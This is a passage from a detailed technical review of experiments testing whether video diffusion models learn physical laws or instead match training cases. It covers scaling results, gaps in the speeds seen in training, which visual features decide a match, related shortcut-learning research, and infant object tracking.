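where N is the number of balls, T is the set of frames that count, |T| is the number of those frames, vᵢₜ is the measured velocity of ball i in frame t, and v̂ᵢₜ is its true velocity in the simulator. So e is the average error in velocity, in units per second. Frames in which part of a ball is out of view don't count. This affects many videos, since a ball at speed 4 would travel 12.8 units in 3.2 seconds. In the collision task, only frames after the impact count. Locating balls from pixels is slightly inexact, so even the simulator's own videos of uniform motion have an error of about 0.010, which is effectively the best score a model can get.

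### More data and larger models

The models were nearly perfect inside the training range. On uniform motion, the smallest model had an error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 videos, and the 310-million-weight model had an error of 0.012 after training on 3 million. Outside the range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high.

Scaling did not close this gap. The 89.5-million-weight model had an out-of-distribution error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The 456-million-weight model did no better with the largest dataset, and the collision and parabola tasks showed the same gap. Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for video models to discover physical laws. Their results support this conclusion when the range of speeds and sizes is fixed, where extra videos only fill the small spaces between existing ones.

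The main text and its plot give the dataset sizes as 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, but the appendix gives 3,000, 30,000 and 3 million. It is therefore unclear whether the experiment scaled the data by a factor of 100 or 1,000. The 0.012 and 0.427 are unaffected, because both versions agree on the largest size.

As with the long list in the toy task, the in-distribution scores on uniform motion don't show whether the models learned a rule or matched cases. If 30,000 videos form an even grid of about 173 radii and 173 speeds, copying the nearest speed would be wrong by at most 0.009, which is less than the measurement error. Collisions are more informative because they vary in four quantities, and 30,000 videos allow only about 13 values of each. Neighbouring speeds are then about 0.25 apart, and copying the nearest collision would typically give an error of 0.06 or more. The models'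 in-distribution errors stayed within about 0.03, so their method was more accurate than copying whole clips.

A similar calculation suggests that, outside the training range, the generated balls probably kept part of their unfamiliar speed on average. If a third of the test videos changed only the radius, and the new speeds were spread evenly over the two test ranges, copying the nearest training speed would give an average error of about 0.7 on uniform motion. Reverting to the average training speed of 2.5 would give at least 1.7. The actual errors were lower, between about 0.3 and 0.45. The calculation is rough because Kang and colleagues don't report the three kinds of test video separately.

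The evidence contradicts two simpler explanations for the failure. The first is that compressing the videos destroys information about speed, but compressing and restoring the uniform-motion videos raised their error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105. The second is that the models can't determine speed from three frames. Kang and colleagues tested this by giving some collision models the starting state as numbers or as a written description. In-distribution errors stayed about the same, while out-of-distribution errors rose slightly with numbers and substantially with text.

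Other networks can judge unfamiliar speeds. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about videos. It was trained on speed ratios of 1, 2 and 3, and it answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time at ratios of 1.6, 2.5 and 4. But answering a question about speed doesn't require drawing the motion that follows.

Later work has found the same weakness in other video generators. In *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026), a standard video diffusion transformer drifted from the true motion on similar tasks, although a model with a different design extrapolated much better. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested a video model that also takes actions as input, such as pushing a cube or pouring water, in eight simulated environments. The model did well under familiar conditions and consistently worse under unfamiliar ones, especially in the moving parts of the picture.

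### A missing range of speeds

An average error shows that a model fails but not what it does instead. To find out, Kang and colleagues trained models on sets of 200,000 videos of uniform motion that left out the middle of the speed range. In one training set, the balls moved at speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, and the test balls moved at speeds in between. The table shows what three strategies would produce.

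| Speed in the opening frames | Rule | Nearest case | Reversion to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |

On a plot of generated speed against speed in the opening frames, a model that follows the rule produces a diagonal line, one that copies the nearest training case produces a step at 2.5, and one that reverts to the mean produces a flat line. The plot is needed to tell the last two apart, because both have an average error of 0.625 when test speeds are spread evenly across the gap.

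In Kang and colleagues' plot, balls from the missing range tend to come out slow or fast, like the training balls, instead of keeping the speed they had in the opening frames. This rules out both the diagonal and a flat line at 2.5, because hardly any ball would then be slow or fast. It also counts against the straight-line learner from the toy task, which would connect the two groups of training speeds along the diagonal.

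A diffusion model could also ignore its opening frames and produce a random training motion. Each test ball would then come out slow half the time and fast half the time, whatever its starting speed. If the model matches cases, starting speeds below 2.5 should mostly give slow balls and speeds above 2.5 should mostly give fast ones. Kang and colleagues describe a shift towards the training speeds, which fits case matching, but they don't report how sharply the output changes from slow to fast around 2.5 or how often a ball moved at the more distant training speeds.

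With a narrower gap, the models generated most of the missing speeds correctly. Restoring part of the missing range also helped, even though the number of videos stayed the same. Pure copying would also improve somewhat, since the error from copying the nearest speed can't exceed half the width of the gap. But when a generated ball moves at a speed found in no training video, the model can't have copied its motion from a single clip. It must be blending slower and faster motions, or using a relation that holds only between nearby speeds. Either would place the model between case matching and rule learning, and closer to case matching when the gap is wide.

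### Holes in the collision data

In the collision task, Kang and colleagues removed square regions from the plane formed by the two incoming speeds. They trained on the rest and tested every pair of speeds with a range of ball sizes. When training data surrounded the missing square, the error inside it was about as low as elsewhere. They add on their project page that this was true even when the square was very large. Errors were large for pairs of speeds outside the convex hull of the training data.

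The hull can't fully explain the difference, because the missing speeds in uniform motion are also inside it. A more likely reason is that a square hole removes only certain pairings of speeds, so each speed still appears in training. If training omits collisions in which both balls move at speeds between 2 and 3, it still includes balls moving at 2.5 that meet slower or faster partners. In the uniform-motion test, no training ball moves at 2.5.

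The arithmetic of collisions also makes a hole easier to fill. Kang and colleagues describe the task as learning a nonlinear function. The outcome does depend nonlinearly on the sizes of the balls, but for two given balls that meet head-on it is linear in their velocities. If m₁ and m₂ are the masses and v₁ and v₂ the incoming velocities, the first ball leaves with velocity

v₁′ = ((m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

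If the first ball is twice as heavy as the second, its velocity after an elastic collision is (v₁ + 2v₂)/3, where v₁ and v₂ are the incoming velocities. Incoming velocities of 1 and −1 give −1/3, and velocities of 3 and −3 give −1. If training omits the pair 2 and −2, averaging those two results gives the correct answer, −2/3. A model could therefore make good predictions in this gap by blending neighbouring collisions, without having learned that collisions conserve momentum and energy.

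Blending does not work outside the hull, because every weighted average of training points lies within it. The model would have to continue the trend beyond its examples, and its large errors show that it didn't do so reliably.

### Slow balls that turn around

Kang and colleagues also trained two models on uniform motion with speeds from 2.5 to 4.0. In one training set, every ball moved from left to right. For the other, they flipped videos horizontally during training, so balls moved in both directions. They then tested both models on slower balls moving right at speeds of 1.0 to 2.5.

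The model trained without mirrored videos kept these balls moving right but tended to make them too fast. The model trained with mirrored videos sometimes made a slow ball turn around immediately after the opening frames. A mirrored video follows the same law as the original, so adding mirrored videos should not change the predictions of a model that has learned the law. The difference between the two models is strong evidence that their predictions outside the training range depend on the particular motions in the training set.

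Kang and colleagues' explanation is less secure. They suggest that the model identifies reversed videos as the closest match for a slow ball. If closeness is measured by velocity, this is wrong, because a forward ball is closer at every speed they tested. For example, a ball moving right at speed 1.0 differs by 1.5 from the slowest forward training ball and by 3.5 from the slowest reversed one, whose velocity is −2.5. If closeness were measured by speed regardless of direction, forward and reversed clips would match equally well and about half the slow balls should turn around, but they saw reversals only occasionally.

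Comparing the pictures doesn't favour the reversed clip either. Suppose three balls of the same size line up in the middle opening frame. The slow ball moves right at speed 1.0, the forward ball moves right at 2.5 and the reversed ball moves left at 2.5. In the frames before and after, the slow ball is 0.15 units from the forward ball and 0.35 units from the reversed one. The balls are at least 1.4 units across, so all three clips look much alike, but the forward clip is still closer to the slow one.

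The model might reverse some balls because it matches velocities loosely and sometimes picks a clip that isn't the closest, but only if its matching becomes much looser away from the training data. A Gaussian kernel of width 1.5 on velocity would pick a reversed clip for about 6% of balls at speed 1 and 0.5% at speed 2. But it would also turn a ball at speed 3 into one with almost any speed between 2.5 and 4, whereas the models in the scaling experiments were accurate to about 0.01 inside their range.

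The reversals look less strange when compared with the missing-speed experiment. If leftward motion counts as negative, the flipped training set has a gap from −2.5 to 2.5 that contains every slow ball. A ball at speed 1 is 70% of the way from −2.5 to 2.5, and when it reverses, it ends up on the leftward side of the gap. The equivalent error in the earlier experiment would be a ball at speed 3 that comes out slow.

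So "closest match" needs a measure of distance other than plain velocity. Kang and colleagues suggest distance in the compressed latent when they discuss feature conflicts, but they haven't shown that this measure puts a reversed clip nearest to a slow ball. They also don't report how often balls reversed or at which speeds. If reversals were more common at lower speeds, some loose form of velocity matching would be more plausible. If they depended on the ball's position in the picture, the match might be based on position.

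Reversals may also have affected the scaling results, because Kang and colleagues flipped training videos by default. If a ball speeds up from 0.5 to 1, the error is 0.5. If it also reverses direction, the error is 1.5. A few reversals could therefore account for a noticeable part of the error on slow balls.

### Large pretrained models

All the generators in these experiments trained only on simulated balls. Large video generators train on far more varied videos, which might help them learn how objects move. To test this, Kang and colleagues continued training Stable Video Diffusion, an open model released in 2023, on their own uniform-motion videos for 300,000 steps. They then compared it with their 89.5-million-weight model.

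| Uniform motion | In-distribution error | Out-of-distribution error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own videos | 0.0099 | 0.0104 |
| Model trained from scratch | 0.0138 | 0.3583 |
| Fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion | 0.0505 | 0.9081 |

The pretrained model was worse in both columns. Its compression network did not cause this, because restoring compressed videos gave errors of only 0.0103 and 0.0107. Kang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the large difference between internet videos and their simple scenes. That seems reasonable, but it weakens the test. A model that hasn't fully adapted to the familiar speeds is weak evidence of how much pretraining can help at unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning on a narrow range of motion may also have damaged what the model learned in pretraining. The result shows only that pretraining didn't help this model on this task.

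*Pretrained Video Models as Differentiable Physics Simulators for Urban Wind Flows* (2026) reports a more gradual loss of accuracy in a pretrained video model adapted to predict wind around buildings. The model was trained on wind speeds up to 20 metres per second. Its normalised error was between 0.52 and 0.64 within that range and rose gradually beyond it, from 0.57 at 21 metres per second to 0.71 at 27. That last speed is 1.35 times the training maximum, comparable to the factor of 1.5 in the ball experiments. But the errors were already substantial within the training range, so the gradual rise doesn't mean the model extrapolates accurately.

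Much of the evidence on models without fine-tuning comes from Physics-IQ, a benchmark of filmed experiments such as falling dominoes and liquids soaking into paper. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark and found that the tested models' physical understanding was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. On the first leaderboard, in *Physics IQ Benchmark*, the best model scored 29.5% and Stable Video Diffusion scored 14.8%.

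Newer results mostly use a corrected version of the benchmark. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found unclear prompts or irrelevant movement in many of the original tests and changed how the score works. The benchmark now compares each generated video with a real one on where, when and how strongly movement occurs, and on how far the pixels differ. It measures each result against the difference between two real takes of the same experiment, so a score of 100% means that the generated videos are as close to the real ones as a second take would be.

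A single picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the fairer comparison with the ball experiments is a model that receives the first three seconds of a video and predicts the next five. In *Get the Next Moment Right*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested five generators with both kinds of input.

| Generator | Score from one picture (%) | Score from three seconds of video (%) |
|---|---|---|
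| LTX-2.5 | 25.4 | 44.7 |
| MiniMax H3 | 36.4 | 42.9 |
| LTX-Video 0.9.8 | 27.0 | 39.9 |
| MAGI-1 4.5B | 27.6 | 37.6 |
| Wan2.2-VACE | 23.8 | 35.7 |

Every generator did better when it received the earlier part of the motion. Liu and colleagues raised MiniMax H3's score to 47.4% with a separate system that uses a language model to plan each short piece of the video and rejects pieces in which the planned event doesn't occur. In a September 2026 comparison of 17 models, the highest score from a single picture was 45.5%, which *StrucPhysVideo* (Awomo-WM Team, 2026) reported for the team's own model.

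These scores are well below 100%, but a low score doesn't prove that a model is matching cases, because unwanted camera movement also lowers it. With the original prompts, Rädsch and colleagues measured 40.6% for OpenAI's Sora 2 in October 2025 and 15.7% in April 2026. Better prompts raised the April score to 26.5%, largely by reducing camera movement.

Liu and colleagues compared 100 videos from each of two generators with the real recordings and found that most failures were missing or wrong events. In one test, a ball should roll down a glass panel, but Wan2.2-VACE sends it back onto the table. This looks like the reversals in the simulated videos, but nobody has shown that they have the same cause.

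Accidents are a sharper test because they often begin like routine actions. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 videos of mishaps such as falls, spills and cooking mistakes. Annotators marked the moment each mishap became unavoidable, and four video generators had to continue from there. Human reviewers judged a smaller set of the results. When the prompt contained no warning, the generators produced what really happened in only 6.8% to 14.0% of the clips that reviewers could decide. They tended to replace the accident with a routine action, so a person about to fall would carry on as normal.

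Peddi and colleagues then added a warning to the prompt. A language model wrote the warning from only the frames before the marked moment, so it wasn't based on the real outcome. The rate for Wan-2.7 rose from 14.0% to 62.2%, though with a wide margin of error (46% to 78%). The other three generators improved less, to between 9.3% and 19.4%.

Wan-2.7 can therefore generate many of these accidents, but it rarely does so from the frames alone. This fits case matching, since most training videos that begin with someone running along a pavement presumably don't end in a fall. It also fits a model that has learned how bodies fall but can't tell from a short clip that a fall has begun. One of the generators, Cosmos3-Super, uses only the last five frames, about 0.2 seconds of video, to produce its continuation. The annotators also knew what happened next when they marked the moment, whereas the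 generators had to predict it.

The best contrary evidence comes from Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction for tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. It often showed objects floating or falling through air plausibly, and it solved 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. A language model rewrites the prompts before Veo receives them and may have solved some of the tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues checked that a language model alone couldn't reliably solve several important tasks, including the mazes, from the picture.

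### When the training data are unknown

A video model's training data may include videos that resemble a task it was never explicitly trained to do. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Veo 3 separated objects from their surroundings better when they asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because green screens are so common in video. If so, the training data fairly directly affected the model's performance on such a task.

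In the ball experiments, Kang and colleagues could link the ball's reversal to the mirrored videos because they had trained one model with them and one without. For most large generators, outsiders don't know what the training videos contain and can't retrain the model without some of them. If such a model correctly shows a vase falling, it may have learned how gravity works or may be adapting one of thousands of similar clips. A wrong fall may mean that the training data had no similar clips, or that it had plenty and the model matched the wrong ones.

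Peddi and colleagues acknowledge that they call accidents out-of-distribution because accidents depart from routine, and they don't claim that the training data lack them. Most of their clips come from a public collection published in 2020, so the generators may have trained on similar videos or even the same ones. If so, the low scores would be evidence that the generators favour routine continuations even over a close match in their training data, not that they fail on unfamiliar events.

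Fine-tuning restores some control over the training data, because the experimenter chooses the new videos, but the model has still learned from the original ones. Even if the fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion had predicted speeds of 4.5 to 6.0 correctly, this would not have shown that it had learned the rule from the slower balls, because its original training might have included similar motion.

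## Which visual features decide the match

A model that matches cases needs some measure of which training clip is closest, and the balls that turned around suggest that plain velocity is the wrong one. Kang and colleagues tested four features against one another and concluded that their models match training clips by colour first, then size, then velocity, then shape.

### Making two features compete

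Each experiment compares two features, each with two values, which gives four combinations. The model trains on two combinations that share no value, then continues clips that open with the other two. To compare colour with shape, Kang and colleagues trained a model on red balls and blue squares and tested it on blue balls and red squares. A blue ball has the colour of the training squares and the shape of the training balls.

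A model that had learned that objects keep their colour and shape would leave a blue ball unchanged. Matching it to training examples by colour would turn it into a blue square, and matching by shape would turn it into a red ball. The model matched by colour in all 1,400 test clips, turning blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls immediately after the opening frames. When shape conflicted with size or velocity, the model also changed the shape. The researchers suggest that this may be why current video generators often fail to preserve objects' shapes.

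The other three pairs used radii of 0.7 and 1.4 and speeds of 1.0 and 4.0. After training on small red balls and large blue ones, the model enlarged small blue balls and shrank large red ones, keeping the colour in all 202 test clips. When speed conflicted with colour or size, the model changed the speed. The counts show that a trained model behaves consistently from clip to clip, but not how often a second model, trained from scratch on the same data, would make the same choices.

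All six comparisons fit a single order of the four features, but this is limited evidence for a ranking. The comparisons have 64 possible sets of winners, and 24 of them give a consistent order, so winners picked at random would produce a ranking 37.5% of the time.

### Sizes and speeds that vary

When the training data has only two ball sizes, every blue ball has a radius of 1.4, so the model can draw it at the right size from its colour alone. Kang and colleagues also ran three of the comparisons with sizes and speeds that varied over ranges. In those runs, the blue balls were all large but differed in size, so the model had to use the opening frames to draw each one correctly.

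| Features compared | Two fixed values | Ranges of values |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape changes | Not tested |
| Size and shape | Shape changes | Not tested |
| Velocity and shape | Shape changes | Not tested |
| Colour and size | Size changes | Colour stays, size shifts slightly |
| Colour and velocity | Speed changes | Colour stays, speed shifts a lot |
| Size and velocity | Speed changes | Both mostly stay |

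The results with ranges are much less like case matching, except when colour conflicts with speed. Small blue balls came out only slightly too large, and Kang and colleagues say on their project page that colour and size "can be combined" most of the time. They call the model's success with new combinations of size and velocity surprisingly good. Size took slight priority over velocity only for very small fast balls and very large slow ones. But after training on fast blue balls and slow red ones, the model made slow blue balls move much faster than in their opening frames.

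The project page bases its ranking of colour, size and velocity on these results with ranges. The results support ranking colour above velocity, but the evidence for ranking size above velocity is weak because the model usually kept both. When colour conflicted with size, colour never changed, but size shifted only slightly, far less than the complete transformation in the 202 clips.

Learning to read size from the frames may explain why the size shifts shrank. It doesn't fully explain the results for speed, which the model also had to read from the frames. One difference is that a single frame shows a ball's size, but the model has to compare frames to find its speed.

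Kang and colleagues tested whether the shifts came from the conflict with colour by repeating the colour-size and colour-velocity experiments with red balls only. The models then made accurate predictions even for extreme sizes and speeds, which showed that they could draw such balls and that colour had caused the earlier shifts. This control doesn't cover the comparison of size with velocity or any comparison with shape.

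They also replaced the network that compresses the videos with the one from CogVideo, another video generator, and retrained the diffusion model. They then compared velocity with shape, colour and size. After training on slow balls and fast squares, the model turned fast balls into squares and slow squares into balls in all 1,400 test clips. It slowed fast red balls down without changing their colour. Size and velocity again mostly stayed the same, with a slight preference for size at one extreme.

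In the three pairs, colour and size come above velocity, and velocity comes above shape. Kang and colleagues take this as confirmation of the full order, but the pairs don't show whether colour comes above size. Colour and size are also the pair for which the results with ranges differ most from those with fixed values.

### Whether the order is fixed

The ranking of features also depends on how far apart their values are. As in the exemplar formula, a heavily weighted feature can matter less than another if its values are close enough. Red and blue are very different colours, while the large ball has only twice the radius of the small one. If the colours were two similar shades of red, the same difference in size might matter more than colour.

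Diffusion models that generate still pictures provide direct evidence for this. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models to draw a circle from numbers giving its colour and size. The training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles, and the models then had to draw small blue ones. Between experiments, they changed the contrast between red and blue and the difference between the two sizes.

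Early in training, the model's outputs resembled the training group that matched the target on whichever feature, colour or size, differed more. When the target was small blue circles, the model drew large blue ones if the colour contrast was strong and small red ones if the size difference was large.

Park and colleagues' models drew small blue circles correctly after longer training, but longer training might not help the video models. Park and colleagues trained on three of the four combinations of colour and size, so their data included circles of the same size in different colours. The video models' training data had only small red and large blue balls, so every example is consistent with "blue balls are large", and more training on the same clips would not provide a counterexample.

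For the values tested, colour influenced the video models strongly and shape influenced them weakly. How much size and velocity mattered depended on whether training included two values or a range. This more cautious conclusion fits all of these results better than a fixed ranking of the features.

### Counting the pixels that change

Kang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the order. The diffusion model learns by reducing its error in the latent, so the match may depend on the distance in the latent between the test frames and the training clips. In their pixel-based illustration, changing an object's colour alters nearly every pixel on its surface, while changing a ball into a square alters only the corners. Changing its size or velocity falls in between. On this account, the model keeps whichever of two features would alter more pixels if changed, and lets the other change.

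They give no pixel counts, but the radii and speeds in their experiments are enough for a rough check. The table shows how much of the picture each change would alter, in the square units of the simulated world. It assumes that a ball changes size around a fixed centre and that a square just encloses the ball it replaces.

| Change | Ball of radius 0.7 | Ball of radius 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| New colour | 1.54 | 6.16 |
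| Other radius | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Other speed, average over the opening frames | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| Other speed, later frames | 3.08 | 12.32 |
| Square instead of ball | 0.42 | 1.68 |

The explanation works well for colour against shape and for size against shape, since changing the shape alters the least area in both cases. For colour against size, it is right for only one of the two kinds of test ball. Recolouring a small blue ball would alter 1.54 square units and enlarging it would alter 4.62, so the explanation predicts that the model would turn the ball red, but the model enlarged it. The explanation correctly predicts that the model would shrink a large red ball, since shrinking it alters 4.62 units and recolouring it would alter 6.16.

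The explanation still fails when we account for the strength of the colour change. Measured by the sum of squared differences in red, green and blue, pure red is as far from pure blue as either is from white, so on a white background the comparison stays at 1.54 against 4.62. On a black background, a change from blue to red counts twice as much as a change from black to blue, so the comparison becomes 3.08 against 4.62. Recolouring would have to count more than three times as much per unit of area for the explanation to predict the right winner.

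The difference in size also matters. For a small blue ball, growing and turning red would change equal areas of the image if large balls had a radius of 0.99. If their radius were smaller than that, the pixel count would predict that the ball grows. If it were larger, the prediction would be that the ball turns red, and the experiment used a radius of 1.4, well above the threshold.

For velocity, the difference between the images depends on which frames are counted. The table's first speed figures compare a slow and a fast ball that line up in the middle opening frame. In the frames just before and after it, their centres are 0.3 units apart, so the balls overlap almost completely. In later frames, the fast ball is so far ahead that they no longer overlap, and the difference is twice the area of a ball while both are in view.

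If the distance between two clips counts only the opening frames, colour and size correctly rank above velocity, and velocity and shape are nearly equal, with velocity ahead for small balls and shape ahead for large ones. Counting the later frames too puts velocity clearly above shape, but it also puts velocity above colour, which contradicts the experiments. Both choices have some justification. Only the opening frames can guide the match at the start of denoising, but the training error covers the whole clip and so would measure the distance between whole clips.

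Kang and colleagues tested their explanation with red and blue balls and rings, whose shapes differ by more than corners. To turn a red ring into a red ball, the model has to fill the hole, which can alter a large area. The model no longer always kept the colour. It turned some red rings into red balls and others into blue rings.

This is the best evidence for the explanation, because it predicted that the earlier result would weaken. How well the pixel count fits depends on the width of the ring. If the ring and the ball have the same outer edge, filling the hole changes as many pixels as recolouring the ring when the hole's radius is 71% of the ring's outer radius. A thicker ring should keep its colour and become a ball, while a thinner one should keep its shape and change colour. Testing rings with holes of different sizes would be much stricter than relying on mixed outcomes from one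 kind of ring.

### Distance in the latent

Distances in the latent could give colour more weight than pixel counts do. The compressor in the main experiments has the same basic structure as the one in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) passed 300 plain-coloured pictures through Stable Diffusion's compressor and found that brightness and hue varied along separate directions. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) found a shared arrangement of brightness and opposing colours in compressors ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2, a much newer generator.

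*The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) describes the geometry of colour in the latent space of an earlier FLUX model. Three dimensions of the latent accounted for all the variation among 400 plain-coloured pictures. One dimension runs from dark to light. The other two form a circle of hues, with the strongest colours furthest from the centre. The arrangement resembles two cones joined at their bases, with black and white at the tips.

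We can use this shape to estimate how much more a change of colour might count. In an ideal double cone with a base of radius 1, pure red and pure blue are a third of the way round the circle from each other, so the squared distance between them is 3. The squared distance from blue to mid-grey at the centre is 1, and to white or black at the tips more than 1. Recolouring therefore counts exactly three times as much as filling in a grey background, and less than three times as much as filling in a white or black one. The small blue ball keeps its colour only if the factor is above three, so even this geometry would at best produce a tie.

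The estimate leaves out the edges of objects, which could matter a great deal. If the compressor shrinks each side of a picture eightfold, as Stable Diffusion's does, a frame of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The small ball is then little more than two cells wide, and most of the cells it touches also contain background. Plain-coloured pictures can't show what the latent looks like in these mixed cells. Someone with the compressor and the simulated clips could measure the distances directly, and Kang and colleagues suggest more precise measurements as future work.

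### Feature preferences in other networks

Another possible reason colour takes priority is that it is easy to detect. A single pixel can reveal an object's colour, whereas finding its size requires information from a wider area. This would explain why a small blue ball stays blue even though recolouring it would alter fewer pixels. The explanation works less well for velocity, which took priority over shape even though detecting it requires comparing frames.

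*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used nearly the same design on networks that classify pictures. The training pictures showed simple objects on a black background. The objects varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation, but each value of one feature always appeared with the same value of the others, so any single feature predicted the label perfectly. The test pictures combined the values differently, so the label a network assigned showed which feature it was using.

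Colour had the most influence on the match, by a wide margin, in all three types of network tested. Two of them, a plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer, made almost no use of the other features. The third, a ResNet (an image network with connections that skip layers), also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was left out, scale had the most influence. The order is the same as in the video models, except that still pictures have no velocity.

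Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by simplicity. Far more settings of a network's weights compute simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to find a simple function. In their tests, networks preferred the features with shorter descriptions. On this account, a feature doesn't have to cover more pixels to be preferred.

The agreement between the two orders is informative, but the tests differ. A classifier gives a small blue triangle only one label, even when its size and colour point to different labels. A video model can draw the object it was given, with the right size and colour. Its failure is therefore more serious than a classifier's choice between two equally good guesses.

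Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in training, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, they showed a ResNet pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that gave information about the label. When the two objects were equally predictive, the network relied more on the circle as its size relative to the square increased. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network favoured it even if the square predicted the label better.

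This supports part of the pixel explanation, since covering more of the picture made a feature more influential. It also helps explain why fixed values and ranges gave different results in the ball experiments. With two fixed sizes, a ball's colour and its size in the opening frames predict its later size equally well, so the match depends on which feature is more available. With a range of sizes, the size in the opening frames is the better predictor, and it mostly decides the match. Availability and predictive power can be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability also rose when a misleading feature became a better predictor.

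Hermann and colleagues used the tangent kernel to prove that, under simplifying assumptions, networks with ReLU units favour the more available feature, but purely linear networks don't. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) likewise found that networks readily use the features that vary most in the raw data. In its example, where 90% of the digits from 0 to 4 were red and 90% of those from 5 to 9 were green, colour accounted for more of the variation between pictures than the digits did.

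The ranking of features can change with the network's design and the picture's contents. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape together. They measured how much of the variation in the networks' internal activity each feature explained. Colour explained the most in plain convolutional networks and shape explained the most in ResNets, although both kinds of network learned colour most easily. When the pictures contained three objects, colour and texture explained more than shape even in the ResNets.

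These measurements are of internal activity and don't directly predict which feature would determine the answer when features conflict. The networks had learned to report all three features accurately, so even a weakly represented feature could produce correct answers. The results count against treating any ranking of the features as a general property of neural networks, since adding two objects to the picture and reducing the number of answer categories may have been enough to reverse one ranking.

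Conflict tests, which set one visual feature against another, can easily mislead. In a well-known test, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Convolutional networks tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the artificial texture had an advantage because it covered the background as well as the object.

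In one study, researchers removed one visual feature at a time from the pictures. A standard ResNet kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept only 28% when they cut the pictures into a grid of small tiles and shuffled them, which destroys the shapes of parts. By this measure, the network depended much more on local shape than on texture. The importance of each feature also varied with the kind of picture. Networks for medical images depended most on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

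Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a preference is hard to interpret if one feature is easier to recognise. When networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the correct shape in 4% of the original conflict pictures and the correct texture in 21%. The usual score is the proportion of shape answers among the correct ones. A network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers therefore gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, although the second recognises both features far better.

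The ball experiments avoid some of these problems, because the objects are simple and a generated video shows exactly what changed. The models also reproduced size and speed in the red-only control, where colour couldn't interfere. But Kang and colleagues did not adjust the features to be equally noticeable, so their ranking of the features depends on both the model's biases and how strongly the chosen examples differed in each feature.

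A feature's strength also matters in models trained on web data. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested such models on words printed in a conflicting colour, as in the Stroop test from psychology. The models generally went by the word rather than the colour. In more realistic pictures, however, CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, went by whichever was more prominent, such as the colour of a green sign reading "STOP".

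Training data can also determine how well a network distinguishes the values of a feature. *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared networks trained on an infant's visual experience with networks trained on much larger picture collections. The infant-trained networks were good at telling sizes apart but failed with colours, while the others showed the opposite pattern. The difference appeared in networks trained both with and without language, which suggests that it came from the pictures.

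### How infants track objects

Infants also use size before colour when they keep track of objects. In *Object individuation*, Wilcox (1999) showed infants an object disappearing behind one side of a screen and a different object emerging from the other. In some trials, the screen was too narrow to hide both objects. Infants who thought there were two objects should be surprised by this and look longer than when the screen was wide.

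Infants responded in this way to differences in shape or size at 4.5 months, to differences in pattern at 7.5 months, and to differences in colour only at 11.5 months. Poor colour vision can't explain the delay, because infants can reliably tell colours apart by about 2 months. Wilcox notes that colour is irrelevant to the outcome of many physical events. Whether a ball fits through an opening, for example, depends on its size.

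A young infant may treat a green ball that comes out red as the same ball, but not one that comes out as a box. The video models do almost the reverse, preserving an object's colour while letting its shape change. Colour doesn't affect the physics in the simulated videos, but the training error still penalises a wrong colour according to how much it changes the latent.

*Why Not Just Features?* argues that infants may learn how features usually change in familiar events, and look longer when a feature changes differently. The infant results therefore don't necessarily show that infants reason about how many objects there are. If the paper is right, infants would also be judging new events by their resemblance to past ones, and shape and size would count for more than colour.

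## Arithmetic when the neighbouring sums are removed

Hu and colleagues cut squares out of tables of sums and trained networks on the rest. Most of the networks failed on the sums inside the missing squares. These results led Kang and colleagues to ask whether video models also match cases. In the later collision experiments, however, video models succeeded on cases inside similar square holes in their training data.

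### A square cut out of the addition table

Each of the five tasks turns two whole numbers, a and b, into an answer.

| Task | Inputs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 to 99 | a + b |
| Modular addition | 0 to 112 | Remainder when a + b is divided by 113 |
| Base-9 addition | 0 to 99, written in base 9 | a + b, written in base 9 |
| Linear regression | 0 to 99 | a + 2b + 3 |
| Chickens and rabbits | a legs and b heads on a farm | Number of each animal |

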